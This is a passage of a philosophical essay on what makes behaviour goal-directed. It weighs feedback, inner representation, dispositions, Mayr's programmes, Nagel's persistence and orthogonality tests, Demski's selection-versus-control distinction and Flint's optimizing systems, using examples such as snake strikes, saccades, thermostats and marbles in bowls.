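Tugby traces the objection to the philosopher Richard Taylor in 1950, and Israel Scheffler developed it from 1959 on. If a feedback system must by definition receive input from its goal, these searches are not feedback, so purpose can't be the same thing as feedback. Okasha accepts this conclusion and says such cases undermine any attempt to define goal-directedness by feedback alone.

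The objection is right about the 1943 wording, but a feedback loop doesn't need signals from its goal. Taylor himself explained in a note to *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) that negative feedback controls an object when the effects of its behaviour act back on it and oppose what it is doing, so the signals come from those effects. The thermometer in our room responds to the air around it, not to an object called "20 °C". It would work equally well in a new house that had never been that warm.

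Salmon find their home stream largely by smell. Suppose a salmon compares the smell of the water with one it remembers, and keeps searching as long as the two differ. If its home stream has dried up, the salmon still receives signals from the water around it, but they never match the remembered smell. It can therefore steer by feedback toward a condition that nothing in the world now meets. Adding an internal reference value, such as the remembered smell, to the idea of signals from a goal gives the feedback loop a standard that exists whether or not anything satisfies it.

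### Goals that are never reached

A system can also have a goal and never reach it. Ernest Nagel and other mid-twentieth-century philosophers defined goal-directed behaviour by its results. Roughly, a system has a goal if it reaches the same outcome from different starting points and corrects for disturbances along the way. The philosopher Lowell Nissen called definitions like this "trial and success" theories, because they don't allow for failure. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) mentions a machine whose feedback is so poorly damped that it overshoots its target every time. A definition based on success would imply that this machine has no goal.

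We can handle this case quite easily by treating the target as the loop's reference value. A machine that chases a light may keep overshooting it, but it still turns left when the light is on its left and right when the light is on its right. Its correction changes direction at the light, even if the machine never comes to rest there. Similarly, when the heater was too weak for the open window, its running total would have stopped growing only at 20 °C. We can therefore identify a loop's target from how it corrects errors, without waiting for it to reach the target.

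The target is harder to find when we don't know what the system is comparing with what. Scheffler imagined a cat crouching in front of a mousehole that nothing ever comes out of. The crouching would look the same if the cat were waiting for a bird. Tugby describes a baby who cries at night while his parents sleep. He may want milk, or to play, or a cuddle, and if nobody comes, we can't tell which from his behaviour. The cat or the baby may well have an internal reference value, but we can't infer it from one episode of crouching or crying.

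The lamp raises a more serious difficulty, because the heater's error is zero while the room is too cold. Similarly, when a missile homes in on a decoy flare, its sensor shows no error and it hits the flare, but we would say that it missed the aircraft. A reference value can explain why a loop with a lasting error has failed, but not how a loop with no error could have failed. On Powers's view, perhaps we should accept that the missile reached its target and that the people who launched it had a different one.

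### Does the system represent its goal?

Another reply is that a system with a goal contains something that represents the goal. The philosopher Fred Adams argued in 1979 that feedback systems work from a representation of the target and don't need signals from the target itself. In a thermostat, for instance, the position of the dial could represent the desired temperature. Okasha considers inner representation the most promising candidate for what all goal-directed processes have in common. The representation needn't be conscious. A system might compare an inner state that represents the goal with its actual state, and change the actual state to match.

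That is very close to a loop with a stored reference value. The word "representation" adds the idea that the stored state is *about* something, so it or the reading can be wrong. If the heater's reading represents the temperature of the room, then the lamp makes it misrepresent the room, and the heater has failed, as the householder wanted to conclude, even though its error is zero.

But we then need to know why the reading represents the temperature of the room and not that of the air beside the lamp. The thermostat's users take it to be about the room, but their interpretation can't settle the matter if the goal is supposed to belong to the thermostat itself. Tugby points out that a representation that gives a missile its own goal must represent something for the missile, and not only for people who interpret it. Tugby doubts that anything as simple as a thermostat can have such a representation,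 and also suspects that the reply is circular, since the ability to represent things that don't exist may already involve being directed at an end, which is what we were trying to explain.

The reply has trouble with Watt's governor too. One could say the angle of its arms represents the engine's actual speed, but nothing in it represents the speed at which the engine should run. Either the governor has no goal, or the weight of its balls counts as a representation. But Tugby calls the governor a goal-directed system "par excellence", and if the weight of its balls is a representation, almost any part of a machine could be one. Okasha recognizes a similar problem in biology. If the growth of a tadpole into a frog is goal-directed, something in the tadpole, presumably its genes, would have to represent an adult frog. Some philosophers defend this idea, but it is more controversial than the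 idea that brains represent things.

It can also be hard to tell from behaviour whether there is a representation. *Portia* spiders make long detours to reach their prey, and lose sight of it on the way. They seem to scan the ground first, as if planning a route, but according to experiments that Okasha describes, they don't plan. At each moment the spider chooses its direction by a simple rule that depends on whether it can see horizontal lines, and the rule happens to take it along the most direct route. The spider could still represent its prey, but the detour doesn't show that it represents the route.

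So the representation reply works best for people and for animals with fairly complex brains. We have independent reasons to think that the scientists have thoughts about the element they are looking for, and those thoughts specify what they have failed to find. For simpler loops, calling the reference value a representation mostly just renames it.

### Is a goal a kind of disposition?

Another way to try to identify a goal the system didn't reach is to ask what it would have done in other circumstances. On this proposal, the crouching cat is after a mouse because it would have caught a mouse if one had come out. Scheffler noticed that the cat would also have gone for a bowl of cream if someone had put one down, so the proposal gives it too many goals.

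Defining goals by what would have happened can also give too few goals. Tugby imagines that the cat's owner offers it some salmon just as the mouse appears. The cat loses interest in the mouse, so it is false that it would have caught the mouse, even though it was waiting for one. We could add the condition "if its goal had stayed the same", but that uses the idea of a goal to explain what a goal is. We could instead add "if nothing had got in the way", but if that covers anything that stops the cat from catching the mouse, the claim is true of every cat and tells us nothing.

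Philosophers have had the same trouble with dispositions such as being fragile or soluble. C. B. Martin described a live wire with a device that cuts off the power the instant a conductor touches it. The wire is live until then, even though touching it wouldn't make current flow. Many philosophers concluded from cases like this that we can't define dispositions by what would happen, for example by defining "live" as "current would flow if a conductor touched it". They prefer to say that dispositions, or "powers", are real properties that *explain* what would happen.

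A lump of salt that stays dry forever is still soluble, so its solubility is directed at an outcome that never occurs. Tugby suggests that having a goal is having a more complicated power of this sort, which a system can exercise from many starting points and despite many disturbances. Tugby draws on Nicholas Kroll's account, in which a disposition just is a state directed at an end. On this account, an activated disposition either produces the end at once or starts a process that would reach it if uninterrupted.

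An account based on powers handles idle or unlucky systems better than the bare feedback loop does. A heat-seeking missile in storage isn't pursuing anything, but it has the power to pursue a target. A bird of prey that always wounds its victims without killing them may still have the power to kill, but something may keep interfering with it. The account also applies to Watt's governor, which can have a power to steady an engine without representing a speed.

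The appeal to powers is less good at identifying which goal a system has. The whole time the cat is crouching, it has both the power to catch mice and the power to drink cream. One could answer that only one of these powers is active, perhaps because the smell of mice set off the crouching. Tugby discusses a doctor who is physically able both to heal people and to murder them, and says that her immediate power is the power to heal, given her benevolent nature. But this seems to use the doctor's aim to decide which power matters, when the power was supposed to explain the aim.

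The lamp causes the same problem. It interferes with the heater's power to bring the room to 20 °C, but not with its power to bring the reading to 20 °C. On Kroll's account, the end is what would come about without interruption, so we have to know whether the lamp is an interruption before we can say what the end is. Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed out in 1950 that a weapon can persistently pursue targets its designer never intended, which counts against leaving the question to the heater's designer.

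Some critics object more generally that Kroll's "directedness" is no easier to understand than the dispositions it is meant to explain. Tugby answers that salt's solubility is directed at dissolving as a *type* of event, and that such types exist as abstract objects even if no event of that type ever happens. This is a form of Platonism, which is a lot to accept just to explain a thermostat.

Impossible goals are harder still to explain. Tugby borrows Douglas Ehring's example of Smith, who is trying to accelerate a spaceship past the speed of light. It is odd to say that Smith has a power to do this. Tugby suggests that abstract types might exist for physically impossible things, but probably not for logically impossible ones. The account would then not cover the people who spent years trying to square the circle with a ruler and compass.

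A reference value can specify a physically impossible goal. Smith could set the ship's controls to a speed faster than light, and they would show an error forever, as our heater does when set to 20 °C in a heatwave. The goal of squaring the circle probably requires something more like a representation, since it is hard to say what reading would show that a person had done it.

### Purposes without an end point

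Many definitions of a goal, including the one from 1943, assume that the behaviour ends when the goal is reached. The biologist Ernst Mayr, whose views Okasha describes, similarly held that a goal-directed process has an end point and stops when it reaches it. This fits a salmon's journey but not the regulation of body temperature, which Mayr also counted as goal-directed. The regulation continues for as long as the animal lives, even though each bout of shivering ends.

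A reference value doesn't have this problem, because a feedback loop can hold a value indefinitely as well as reach it once. Worley's example, staying alive, consists largely of keeping things like temperature and blood sugar within certain limits, so it fits the feedback account fairly well.

Compassion, the other example from *The Purpose of Purpose*, is harder because there is no obvious quantity to measure. Powers's theory leaves room for it. In the foreword to Powers's *Living Control Systems*, Richard Marken explains that a control system can in principle control anything it can perceive, however complex. Powers's hierarchy goes up from simple observations to principles, and then to "system concepts", which are something like a person's whole outlook. Compassion could be one of these principles. Someone who noticed that they had been treating a colleague coldly would perceive an error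 and correct it by apologizing or offering to help. Their actions would vary a great deal while the principle stayed the same.

This is plausible as a description of how people keep to their principles, but a reference value has to be set at some level, and it isn't clear what the right amount of compassion would be. If the answer is "as much as possible", we could represent it by a value that is always out of reach. But a heater set to 100 °C would run at full power all the time and couldn't add more heat when someone opened a window, so it would have become a preset heater. A person who tried to be as compassionate as possible would also still have to choose whom to help first, and an unreachable reference value doesn't determine that choice.

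Compassion may be better understood as responding to suffering when one comes across it. The reference value would then be zero suffering that one knows about and could relieve. On a good day there might be nothing to do, just as a thermostat leaves the heating off on a warm afternoon, but the purpose would still be there. It helps to think of compassion as a disposition, because a person can be compassionate while asleep or alone.

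The problem of the lamp remains. If people act to control what they perceive, then a compassionate person is trying to perceive that nobody is suffering, and a drug that made everyone look happy would work as well as helping. Most compassionate people would refuse to take it. A defender of Powers could reply that they decide before taking the drug, when they can still foresee that other people would go on suffering, and that this thought produces a large error. I think this reply works, but it relies on a perception that is about other people and can be mistaken about them, whereas the heater has only a reading.

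## Can behaviour without feedback have a purpose?

A snake may have no feedback while it strikes, whereas the heater at least has a reading, even if a lamp can falsify it. Rosenblueth and colleagues guessed that signals from the snake's eyes would reach its muscles too late to change the strike. They still classed the strike as purposeful, which is hard to reconcile with their remark that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback.

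Nahas suggests that the paper uses "feedback" in two senses. In the weaker sense, a signal from the goal only has to start the behaviour. In the stronger sense, signals must keep modifying it. The snake sees the frog and then strikes, so its strike involves feedback only in the weaker sense. This reading makes the paper consistent, but it greatly weakens its position. The feedforward heater also gets a signal before it acts, from its outdoor thermometer. If that is enough for purpose, then purpose doesn't require feedback.

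The paper's machine that someone sets in advance to hit a lamp doesn't meet even the weaker requirement, since signals from the lamp reach only the person who aims the machine. The paper also classifies throwing a stone at a moving target as feedback behaviour, with second-order prediction, although nobody can correct the stone's path once it is in the air. The three men may have been thinking of the thrower, who can watch the target until he releases the stone.

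### How fast is too fast?

High-speed cameras have since confirmed that many strikes are very fast. Cleuren, Rule and colleagues (2025), in *Kinematics of strikes in venomous snakes*, filmed 36 species at a thousand frames a second as they bit warm cylinders of gel marked with two dots for eyes. Of the vipers, 84 per cent reached the gel in under 90 milliseconds and 55 per cent within 60. Some strikes went wrong as one would expect if the snake couldn't adjust them. A few snakes misjudged the distance and barely reached the gel, and one viper reached it sooner than expected and broke a fang.

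Live prey makes the problem harder. *Rattlesnakes are extremely fast and variable when striking at kangaroo rats* describes eight strikes in the wild, four of which missed. Two missed because of the snake's own error. In the other two, the kangaroo rat jumped completely clear of the snake's path 24 or 30 milliseconds after it began to move. To hit the rat, a snake would have to see the jump and change course within that time.

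These figures support the 1943 guess but don't quite prove it, because they measure how long a strike lasts, not how quickly a snake can respond to what it sees. They also don't support it for every snake. One member of the cobra family took about a third of a second on average to reach the gel, which may well be long enough for a correction.

Human eye movements allow a better comparison, because physiologists have timed both the movement and the visual system's response. When we look from one thing to another, our eyes jump in a movement called a saccade. *Error Correcting Mechanisms during Antisaccades* (Bedi, Goltz and colleagues, 2013) reports that a jump of 15 to 20 degrees lasts about 50 to 80 milliseconds, while the visual system takes about 80 to 100 milliseconds to respond. Vision is also suppressed around the start of the jump. Older theories therefore treated saccades as ballistic,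 meaning that they can't be corrected once they have started.

But the brain could also correct a movement without using sight. In an influential model by the physiologist David Robinson, the brain uses a copy of the command it sends to the eye muscles to estimate how far the eye has turned. It subtracts this estimate from the intended position and adjusts the command while the eye is still moving. Bedi and colleagues describe an experiment by Xu-Wilson and others that supports the model. A magnetic pulse to the head disturbed people's saccades partway through, but their eyes still ended up close to the target.

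Bedi and colleagues asked 14 people to look at the mirror image of a dot's position, where there was usually nothing to see. On half the trials, a dot appeared at the correct place once the eyes were moving. Saccades that took longer to slow down ended closer to the target, whether or not the dot appeared. That fits an internal correction that doesn't use sight, though it is only a correlation. An earlier study by Heath and others also concluded that such corrections play a smaller part in this task than in ordinary saccades.

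Robinson's loop is an odd sort of feedback because its "sensor" monitors the brain's own commands instead of the eye's position. It can correct a command that went wrong on its way out, but if someone physically held the eye still, its copy of the command would still indicate that the eye was turning. So a saccade falls somewhere between steering and prediction. A snake could have a similar internal loop, which could correct its strike even though the strike is too fast to correct by sight.

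Arm movements are slower, and people do correct them by sight. *Spatial Accuracy of Predictive Saccades Determines the Performance of Continuous Visuomotor Action* describes experiments in which the target jumped after a person had begun to reach for it. The hand usually changed course within 170 milliseconds, and sometimes within 100, even when the target jumped during a saccade and the person never noticed. Someone throwing a stone may therefore be steering for part of the throw. The thrower can't steer the stone after letting go, but still threw it to hit something.

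### Mayr's stored programme

Ernst Mayr did not think that feedback was the essence of goal-directed behaviour. In *Idea of Teleology* (1992) he defined a goal-directed process as one that owes its direction to a programme, meaning coded or prearranged information that controls the process and leads it toward a goal. The programme is material and exists before the process begins, so the future goal doesn't have to cause earlier events.

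Some programmes are "closed", with complete instructions in an animal's DNA. Mayr thought most insect instincts were like this. Others are "open", with gaps for experience to fill. A gosling hatches with a programme for following its parent, but has to learn what its parent looks like. A programme can also be in the nervous system. A male turkey's genes direct the growth of his brain, which then directs each movement when he displays to a hen.

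Mayr accepted that negative feedback is important, especially in embryos, which are constantly in danger of developing wrongly. But he thought that feedback only helps a process reach its goal more precisely, and that the process is goal-seeking because of the mechanism that starts it.

There is a good argument for this. A torpedo usually misses if we disconnect the sensor that lets it correct its course, but if we remove whatever sends it after ships, the sensor has nothing to correct. The programme can also supply the reference value, which a feedback loop has to be given. It covers the salmon whose stream has dried up, since the salmon's goal was never in the stream. It also covers the snake, because the instructions for striking exist before the strike, whether or not the snake can change course.

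Mayr could also explain why an animal would act without feedback. His earlier essay "Cause and Effect in Biology", excerpted in *Darwin-L Message Log 1:153* (1993), points out that a programme for reacting instantly and correctly to food, enemies or mates improves an animal's chances of survival, and that a programme that also allows for learning and feedback improves them further. But a snake that waited for feedback during its strike would often lose the frog.

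The view needs to exclude processes that merely end up somewhere, which Mayr called "teleomatic". A river reaches the sea and hot iron cools only because general natural laws act on the properties of the material. If a falling stone kills a climber, we could have predicted where it would land, but nothing in the stone specified killing the climber.

### Nagel's objections

Ernest Nagel thought the view counted too many behaviours as goal-directed. His best-known counterexample was the knee jerk, which seems to be programmed but hardly anyone would call goal-directed. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, explains that for Nagel the reflex lacked persistence, the tendency to keep a process on course by compensating for disturbances.

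Mayr replied that some reflexes do have goals. The eyelid closes when something comes near the eye, and it is natural to say that it closes to protect the eye. He thought the knee jerk was probably just a side effect of how certain nerves work, like the sound of a heartbeat. This is plausible about blinking, but it weakens his definition, because both reflexes run along fixed pathways that the body built in advance. If blinking is programmed and the knee jerk isn't, the difference seems to be that blinking is useful. Usefulness would then determine which reflexes have goals, though Mayr meant the programme to determine that.

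The knee jerk is also a weak example for Nagel. The doctor's tap stretches the thigh muscle and the reflex contracts it, as we would expect from a feedback loop that resists changes in the muscle's length. The reflex looks purposeless because the tap is over so quickly that there is no stretch left to resist.

Nagel also objected that we can't see the programme. We watch an animal to decide whether it is pursuing something, so he thought a definition should rely on what we can observe. Suppes (1980), in a review of Nagel's *Teleology Revisited*, agreed. Okasha rightly replies that this confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how we find out that it is. People could recognize water long before they knew that it is made of hydrogen and oxygen, which is what makes it water.

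In practice, though, we can't see the programme, so we can't tell from one strike whether the snake's programme specifies a result or only a response. Mayr wrote that we infer the programme's existence from behaviour, and that it contains both a blueprint of the goal and instructions for using the blueprint. The programme we infer from the strike might specify a result, such as having the frog in the snake's jaws. Or it might specify only a response, so that a small moving shape at a certain distance and angle triggers a certain pattern of muscle contractions. The preset heater from earlier has an instruction of the second kind, because it stores a setting of 2 kW but not the temperature of 20 °C.

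Nagel's own account, which defines goals by results, has the opposite fault. Suppes remarks in the review that it doesn't contradict the programme view. That is true in most cases, such as a salmon's journey, which could pass both tests. But the two accounts disagree about the snake if it can't adjust its strike, because the strike then has no persistence and so, by Nagel's test, no goal.

Okasha rejects the genetic programme for a different reason. Whether a cell uses a gene often depends on conditions outside the cell, so the genome is not much like a fixed set of instructions. This is a serious problem for Mayr's account of embryos, but less of one for the snake's strike, where the relevant programme would be in the nervous system. But even with Okasha's preferred alternative, an inner state that represents the goal, we still have to ask whether anything in the snake compares a result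 with a target before it moves.

### Choosing a throw in advance

*Selection vs Control*, by the AI researcher Abram Demski, distinguishes two things that people call optimization. *Selection* generates many options, evaluates each, and outputs the best. A bad option wastes only the time spent on it, because only the final choice matters. *Control* has only one path through the world. A heat-seeking missile can't fly ten routes and keep the best one, and each turn it makes affects which turns are still open.

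Demski was responding to a definition in an AI safety paper that counts a system as an optimizer only if it searches through options for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. By that definition a thermostat is not an optimizer, and a guided missile probably isn't either. Worley made feedback the essence of purpose, so for him a thermostat is a central case of purpose, while a system that only searches is a doubtful one.

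Imagine a machine that has to throw a ball into a box 10 metres away. It throws from ground level at 45 degrees, and it contains a simple model of flight:

distance = speed² / 9.8

with the distance in metres and the speed in metres per second. The machine simulates ten throws, at speeds of 9.1, 9.3, 9.5 and so on up to 10.9. The slowest lands at 8.45 metres and the fastest at about 12.1. The simulated throw at 9.9 lands almost exactly at 10 metres, so the machine throws the ball once, at 9.9.

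It seems fair to say that the machine threw at that speed *in order to* hit the box. If we move the box to 11.25 metres before it starts, it will choose a speed of 10.5 instead. Now suppose a headwind shortens every throw by a metre, and the machine's model leaves it out. The ball lands at 9 metres instead of 10. The machine cannot detect the miss, and its calculation still shows the ball hitting the box.

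In this version, comparing the ten simulated results with the target doesn't count as feedback, because no simulated throw affects the next one. The machine could run the same ten throws in any order and then pick the best.

We can build a second machine that does have a loop. It first simulates a throw at 9.1 metres per second, finds that it falls 1.55 metres short, and increases the speed by half a metre per second for every metre of shortfall. The next simulated throw, at 9.875, falls 5 centimetres short, and the one after that is within a millimetre. Each result changes the next attempt and reduces the error, so this is negative feedback. But the loop adjusts only the plan. It would correct a memory fault that changed the speed halfway through the calculation, but it can't correct for the wind, and the real ball still lands at 9 metres.

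A third machine could skip the imagining. It measures the distance to the box, multiplies by 9.8 and takes the square root. It also throws at 9.9, and it adjusts if someone moves the box. From outside, we could tell the three machines apart only by small differences in accuracy. If purpose requires comparing imagined results with a target, the first two machines have a purpose and the third doesn't. Rosenblueth and his co-authors could not have accepted that, since they classified behaviour only by inputs and outputs.

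Demski connects the distinction between selection and control to the one between map and territory. We judge a search by how well its choice does in the model, and a controller by what happens in the world. The first machine is a nearly perfect selector and, on a windy day, a poor controller. Demski is not sure that selection and control are two kinds of system, and suspects they may be two ways of analysing systems. A chess program involves both selection and control. It searches through thousands of moves before it makes one, but then the opponent replies, and it has to search again from a position that may be unfavourable.

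### Looking for the loop elsewhere

Someone who thinks that purpose requires feedback can reply that we have looked for feedback over too short a stretch of behaviour. Suppose the throwing machine gets a second ball and a camera. The camera records that the first throw fell a metre short, so the machine throws the second ball half a metre per second faster. It lands about 4 centimetres past the 10-metre mark, and the machine needed no information about the wind. The series of throws involves feedback because the result of the first throw corrects the second, even though nothing corrects either ball in flight.

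What we see during a saccade, a fast eye movement, comes too late to correct that saccade but can help adjust later ones. In *Brain Processing of Visual Information during Fast Eye Movements Maintains Motor Performance*, Panouillères, Gaveau and colleagues (2013) moved a target just as people's eyes began to jump toward it, and hid it when the eyes stopped. People's later saccades gradually changed to allow for the shift.

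This reply explains how fast movements stay accurate, and it gives a purpose to habits and skills. It does less well with single acts. A snake's first strike would have no purpose until there had been a second, or at least until the snake had become able to learn from a miss. There is also a mismatch between the two targets. The loop that adjusts the eyes over many trials keeps their jumps accurate in general, whereas the purpose of this particular jump is to look at *that* dot. (One could look further back, to corrections made by natural selection, but then the purpose would depend on the snake's ancestry.)

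The feedback loop could instead be inside a model. This reply fits people planning something they can do only once, and it fits the second throwing machine exactly. To include the first machine, we would have to stretch "feedback" to cover any comparison of a predicted result with a target. Either way, the reply gives up the most valuable feature of feedback, its ability to deal with disturbances nobody thought of, because a loop inside a model deals only with errors that the model represents. The reply also makes purpose depend on how a system calculates, so we might have to examine the inside of a machine or neural network before we could say whether it had a purpose.

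The most natural reply seems to be that a snake's strike is only part of a hunt. In half of the viper species that Cleuren and colleagues filmed, the snake pulled out one or both fangs after the first bite and put them back at a better angle, apparently only when the first bite was poor. If the snake had only just reached the gel, it would "walk" its fangs forward one side at a time until it had a better grip. So the snake may not be able to correct the strike itself, but it senses how the strike turned out and responds. Similarly, when a saccade falls short, a second, smaller one usually makes up much of the difference within about a quarter of a second.

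On this view the purpose belongs to the snake, not to a single strike. This seems right, since a feedback loop can act in bursts, and we don't ask whether one minute of heating has a purpose apart from the thermostat that started it. The view also covers a thrown stone, if the thrower watches where it lands and can throw again.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as part of the system. The preset heater's installer would presumably come back if the house were freezing. If we include the installer, the preset heater is in a feedback loop too, and so is a clock whose owner resets it. One way to prevent this is to require the system that acts to also sense the result and correct it. The snake meets this requirement and the heater doesn't, which is the right result. The requirement also excludes a throwing machine that gets only one ball, however carefully it planned the throw.

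If purpose required feedback, some human purposes would also fail to qualify. Suppose a woman writes a will so that her niece will inherit her house. She can't try it several times to see what happens, and she will never find out whether it worked. She gets plenty of feedback while writing, as she rereads the will and changes a clause that a lawyer might misread, but she uses it to correct the document. Her purpose is for her niece to have the house, and she can compare that only with results she imagines. Anyone who says that purpose is feedback must then either count the imagined results as feedback or deny that she had this purpose when she signed.

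## Does everything that settles into a stable state have a purpose?

The woman who signs a will seems to have a purpose without feedback. The definition would also face a problem if things without purposes had feedback. A marble pushed up any side of a bowl rolls back to the bottom. Hardly anyone thinks the marble is trying to get there, but its distance from the bottom shrinks much as a thermostat's error does.

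### The marble's equation and the heater's

Take the heated room again, with proportional control and 0 °C outside. Someone airs it for a few minutes, so that it drops to 15 °C, and then shuts the window. If e is the error, 20 − T, and t is the time in hours, the room's earlier figures give

de/dt = −5e

At first the error is 5 degrees and the room warms at 25 degrees an hour. The warming slows as the room gets closer to 20 °C.

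Now fill the bowl with thick syrup, so that the marble creeps back without swinging. As long as its distance x from the bottom is fairly small,

dx/dt = −kx

Here k depends on the weight of the marble, the shape of the bowl and the thickness of the syrup. If the syrup is thick enough to make k equal to 5, a graph of the marble's distance has exactly the same shape as a graph of the room's error.

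The error in the preset heater's room follows a similar equation, de/dt = −0.5e. The heater always gives 2 kW, but a cool room loses heat more slowly than a warm one, so at 15 °C the room gains more heat than it loses. It also returns to 20 °C, but ten times more slowly. Recovery from a brief disturbance is therefore poor evidence of feedback. The preset heater failed earlier because the frost and the open window were lasting disturbances.

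A lasting disturbance doesn't separate the thermostat from simple physical systems either. In a steady wind a pendulum hangs at an angle, but the proportional heater also settled a degree short in the frost. Integral control removed that error, and a pendulum has an equivalent of integral control too:

| | Heater with integral control | Pendulum in a wind |
|---|---|---|
| What returns to zero | the error, e | the angular velocity, v |
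| How it changes | de/dt = −5e − 5S + D | dv/dt = −cv − (g/L)θ + W |
| What accumulates | dS/dt = ke | dθ/dt = v |

S is the controller's running total, as before, and k now sets how fast it grows. D is the effect of the frost. For the pendulum, θ is a small angle from the vertical, c is the friction, g is the strength of gravity, L is the length, and W is the push of the wind. The angle is the running total of the velocity, as S is of the error. The pendulum tilts in the wind until its velocity is zero, just as S grows in the frost until the error is zero. So if anything that obeys equations of this form counts as feedback, a pendulum is a perfect integral controller of its own velocity.

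In *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, Wimsatt (1970) complained that both critics and defenders of the 1943 essay had accepted the concept of feedback on more or less intuitive grounds. This is a problem because the equations describe a quantity that shrinks but don't specify whether anything senses it.

### Compasses and roulette wheels

In 1943, Rosenblueth and colleagues looked for purposes only among active objects, which supply the energy for their own behavior. They could therefore have excluded the marble, which gets its energy from whoever pushes it up the side of the bowl. But under the same test, a soaring bird counted as passive, and a vulture that glides down to a carcass surely has a purpose.

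By 1950 Rosenblueth and Wiener had accepted that passive behaviour could be purposeful. As Tugby notes, their examples included a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel. A compass needle swings back to north when someone turns it away. An ordinary roulette wheel has no final condition, but presumably the weight gives it one. In their scheme, calling these things purposeful did not imply that they worked by feedback.

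*The Engineering of Purpose* quotes a question from the same 1950 paper, in which Rosenblueth and Wiener imagine a car chasing a man to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis if mechanical sensors and controls were steering the car instead of a human driver. They expected the answer to be "none", because they judged purpose by behaviour. But someone who judges only by behaviour can't deny that a compass has a purpose on the grounds that it has no sensor.

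### Nagel's definition

Nagel also wanted a definition that covered people, animals and machines, but he wanted it to leave out the marble. It requires *persistence*, the making up for disturbances that he found missing from the knee jerk, and *plasticity*, the ability to reach a goal by different routes or from different starting points. Tugby sets out how he made this precise:

1. Choose a system, S, and a state that it can be in, G.
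2. List the parts of S that affect whether it is in G, and give each part a variable for its condition. The values of all these variables at one moment make up the state of S.
3. Start with S in G, and change one value in a way that would take S out of G if the other values stayed the same. Nagel called this a *primary variation*.
4. S is directed toward G if the other values then change so that S stays in G, or returns to it.
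5. Add a variable for the environment, and test changes in that as well.

Let S be the room with its integral-control heater, and let G be a temperature of 20 °C. The relevant parts are the window and the heater. When it is −10 °C outside, the state "shut, 3 kW" holds the room at 20 °C. Opening the window is a primary variation, because "open, 3 kW" would leave the room at 5 °C. The heater then rises to 6 kW, and "open, 6 kW" brings the room back to 20 °C. So the room passes, within the limits of the heater's power, but it would fail with the preset heater, because the power would never change.

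The marble passes as well. Its variables are its position and the force that pushes it along the side of the bowl, and both are zero at the bottom. If someone moves the marble three centimetres up the side, the force changes and the marble rolls back. If the force stayed at zero, the marble would stay where it was put.

Nagel did not think he could simply accept that nearly every process that restores an equilibrium has a goal. Bedau quotes his reason in *Goal-directed systems and the good*: the concept "would therefore be superfluous".

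### Could the correction have been different?

To exclude the marble, Nagel borrowed a condition from Gerd Sommerhoff's work on biology. The variables must be *orthogonal*: at any moment, each could take any value within limits, regardless of the others' values. In particular, the disturbance and the compensation must be able to vary independently.

When the marble is three centimetres up the side, gravity and the slope fix the force along the bowl, but physics allows the heater to give no power, 2 kW or 6 kW when the room is at 15 °C. How much it gives depends on how somebody connected it to a thermometer. Nagel's own example was Watt's governor. If we disconnect it from the steam engine, its arms can have any spread at any engine speed.

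A person can bring a marble back to the centre of a flat tray by tilting the tray. If they tilt it in exact proportion to the marble's distance from the centre, the marble moves just as it would in a shallow bowl. But the person could tilt the tray any way, wherever the marble is, so the tilt matches the marble's position only because they are watching. If they shut their eyes, the marble will probably roll off, whereas a bowl would bring it back to the centre with no one watching.

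Bedau argues that it is hard to say *which* variables must be independent for a system to meet this condition. If any two will do, then a pendulum on a rubber band meets it when the band's length changes with temperature, since temperature and gravity vary independently. But hanging a pendulum on such a band can't give it a goal.

Suppose instead that we require two independent restoring forces. A pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath has two, gravity and magnetism, while our heated room has only the heater. Bedau points out that also requiring the two forces to work together would exclude one of Nagel's favourite cases, the system that keeps the blood at about 90 per cent water. The kidneys remove water and the muscles release it, and each responds separately to the concentration.

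The remaining condition is independence between what pushes the system away and what brings it back, which distinguished the marble from the room above. But in any system that works well, the correction matches the disturbance, so Nagel revised the condition to ignore any match that the system itself brings about. Bedau replies that if the bowl were smashed, the force on the marble would no longer match its displacement. The bowl's structure was therefore bringing about the match, so the revised condition ignores it and the marble meets the condition again.

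One answer to this objection is that smashing the bowl destroys the thing that pushes the marble back, whereas cutting the thermostat's wire leaves a working thermometer and a working heater. We could even reconnect them so that the heater gives more power when the room is too warm. So the test should be whether we can break the link between the error and the correction and leave both ends working. The thermostat, the governor and the person with the tray pass this test, but the marble, the pendulum and the compass don't. The preset heater's room also fails, because the heat it loses depends directly on its temperature.

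On this reading, orthogonality nearly requires a sensor whose connection to the correction we could change. Tugby similarly finds it hard to think of a negative feedback system whose controlling variables are not independent. But we can check for orthogonality only by looking inside the system or interfering with it. If a screen hid the bowl and the tray and we saw only the marble, we couldn't tell them apart.

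### A little purpose

All of this assumes that the marble has no goal. Okasha observes that Nagel and Mayr both assumed they knew which things were goal-directed, apart from a few problem cases, and tested their definitions against that knowledge. One could instead use the definition to determine which things are goal-directed, and say that the marble is, but only slightly.

Nagel, Rosenblueth and Wiener had already accepted that plasticity and persistence come in degrees, and the biologist Daniel McShea has developed the idea more recently. Tugby applies it to the marble, which returns to the bottom of the bowl from any direction inside it but doesn't return if it is placed on the table. A homing missile can reach its target in a far wider range of circumstances, so it is goal-directed to a much higher degree.

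This spares us from finding a sharp boundary between marbles and missiles, but it does need a scale, and the obvious ones give odd results. If we measure the size of the disturbances a system can overcome, a boulder in a deep valley does very well, since it might roll back from hundreds of metres up, whereas our room with a 5.5 kW heater can't get back to 20 °C if someone leaves the window open on a cold day.

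We could count kinds of disturbance instead. The heater copes with frosts, draughts, ovens and parties, while a log across the boulder's path is enough to stop it. This ranks the heater above the boulder, which seems right, but the ranking depends on how we count. A frost and a draught both take heat out of the room, so they could count as one kind of disturbance or two.

Bedau also objects that if every stable system counted as goal-directed, a faulty one would be directed at the wrong goal. The heater with a lamp beside its thermometer is just as persistent as one without, so the degree of persistence can't show that anything has gone wrong.

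### Flint's optimizing systems

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) proposes a definition of optimization rather than purpose, but it suits the degrees view well. An optimizing system tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so if disturbed on the way. Mathematicians call the target set an attractor.

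The definition applies to the whole system, so it doesn't require a separate sensor or controller. Flint's examples include a team of builders in a sealed chamber with everything they need to build a house. If someone removes a few walls at night, the builders put them back the next day. A tree is also an optimizing system, though it can't be divided into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. It grows toward its full size even after losing branches, and if cut off at the base it can grow a new trunk.

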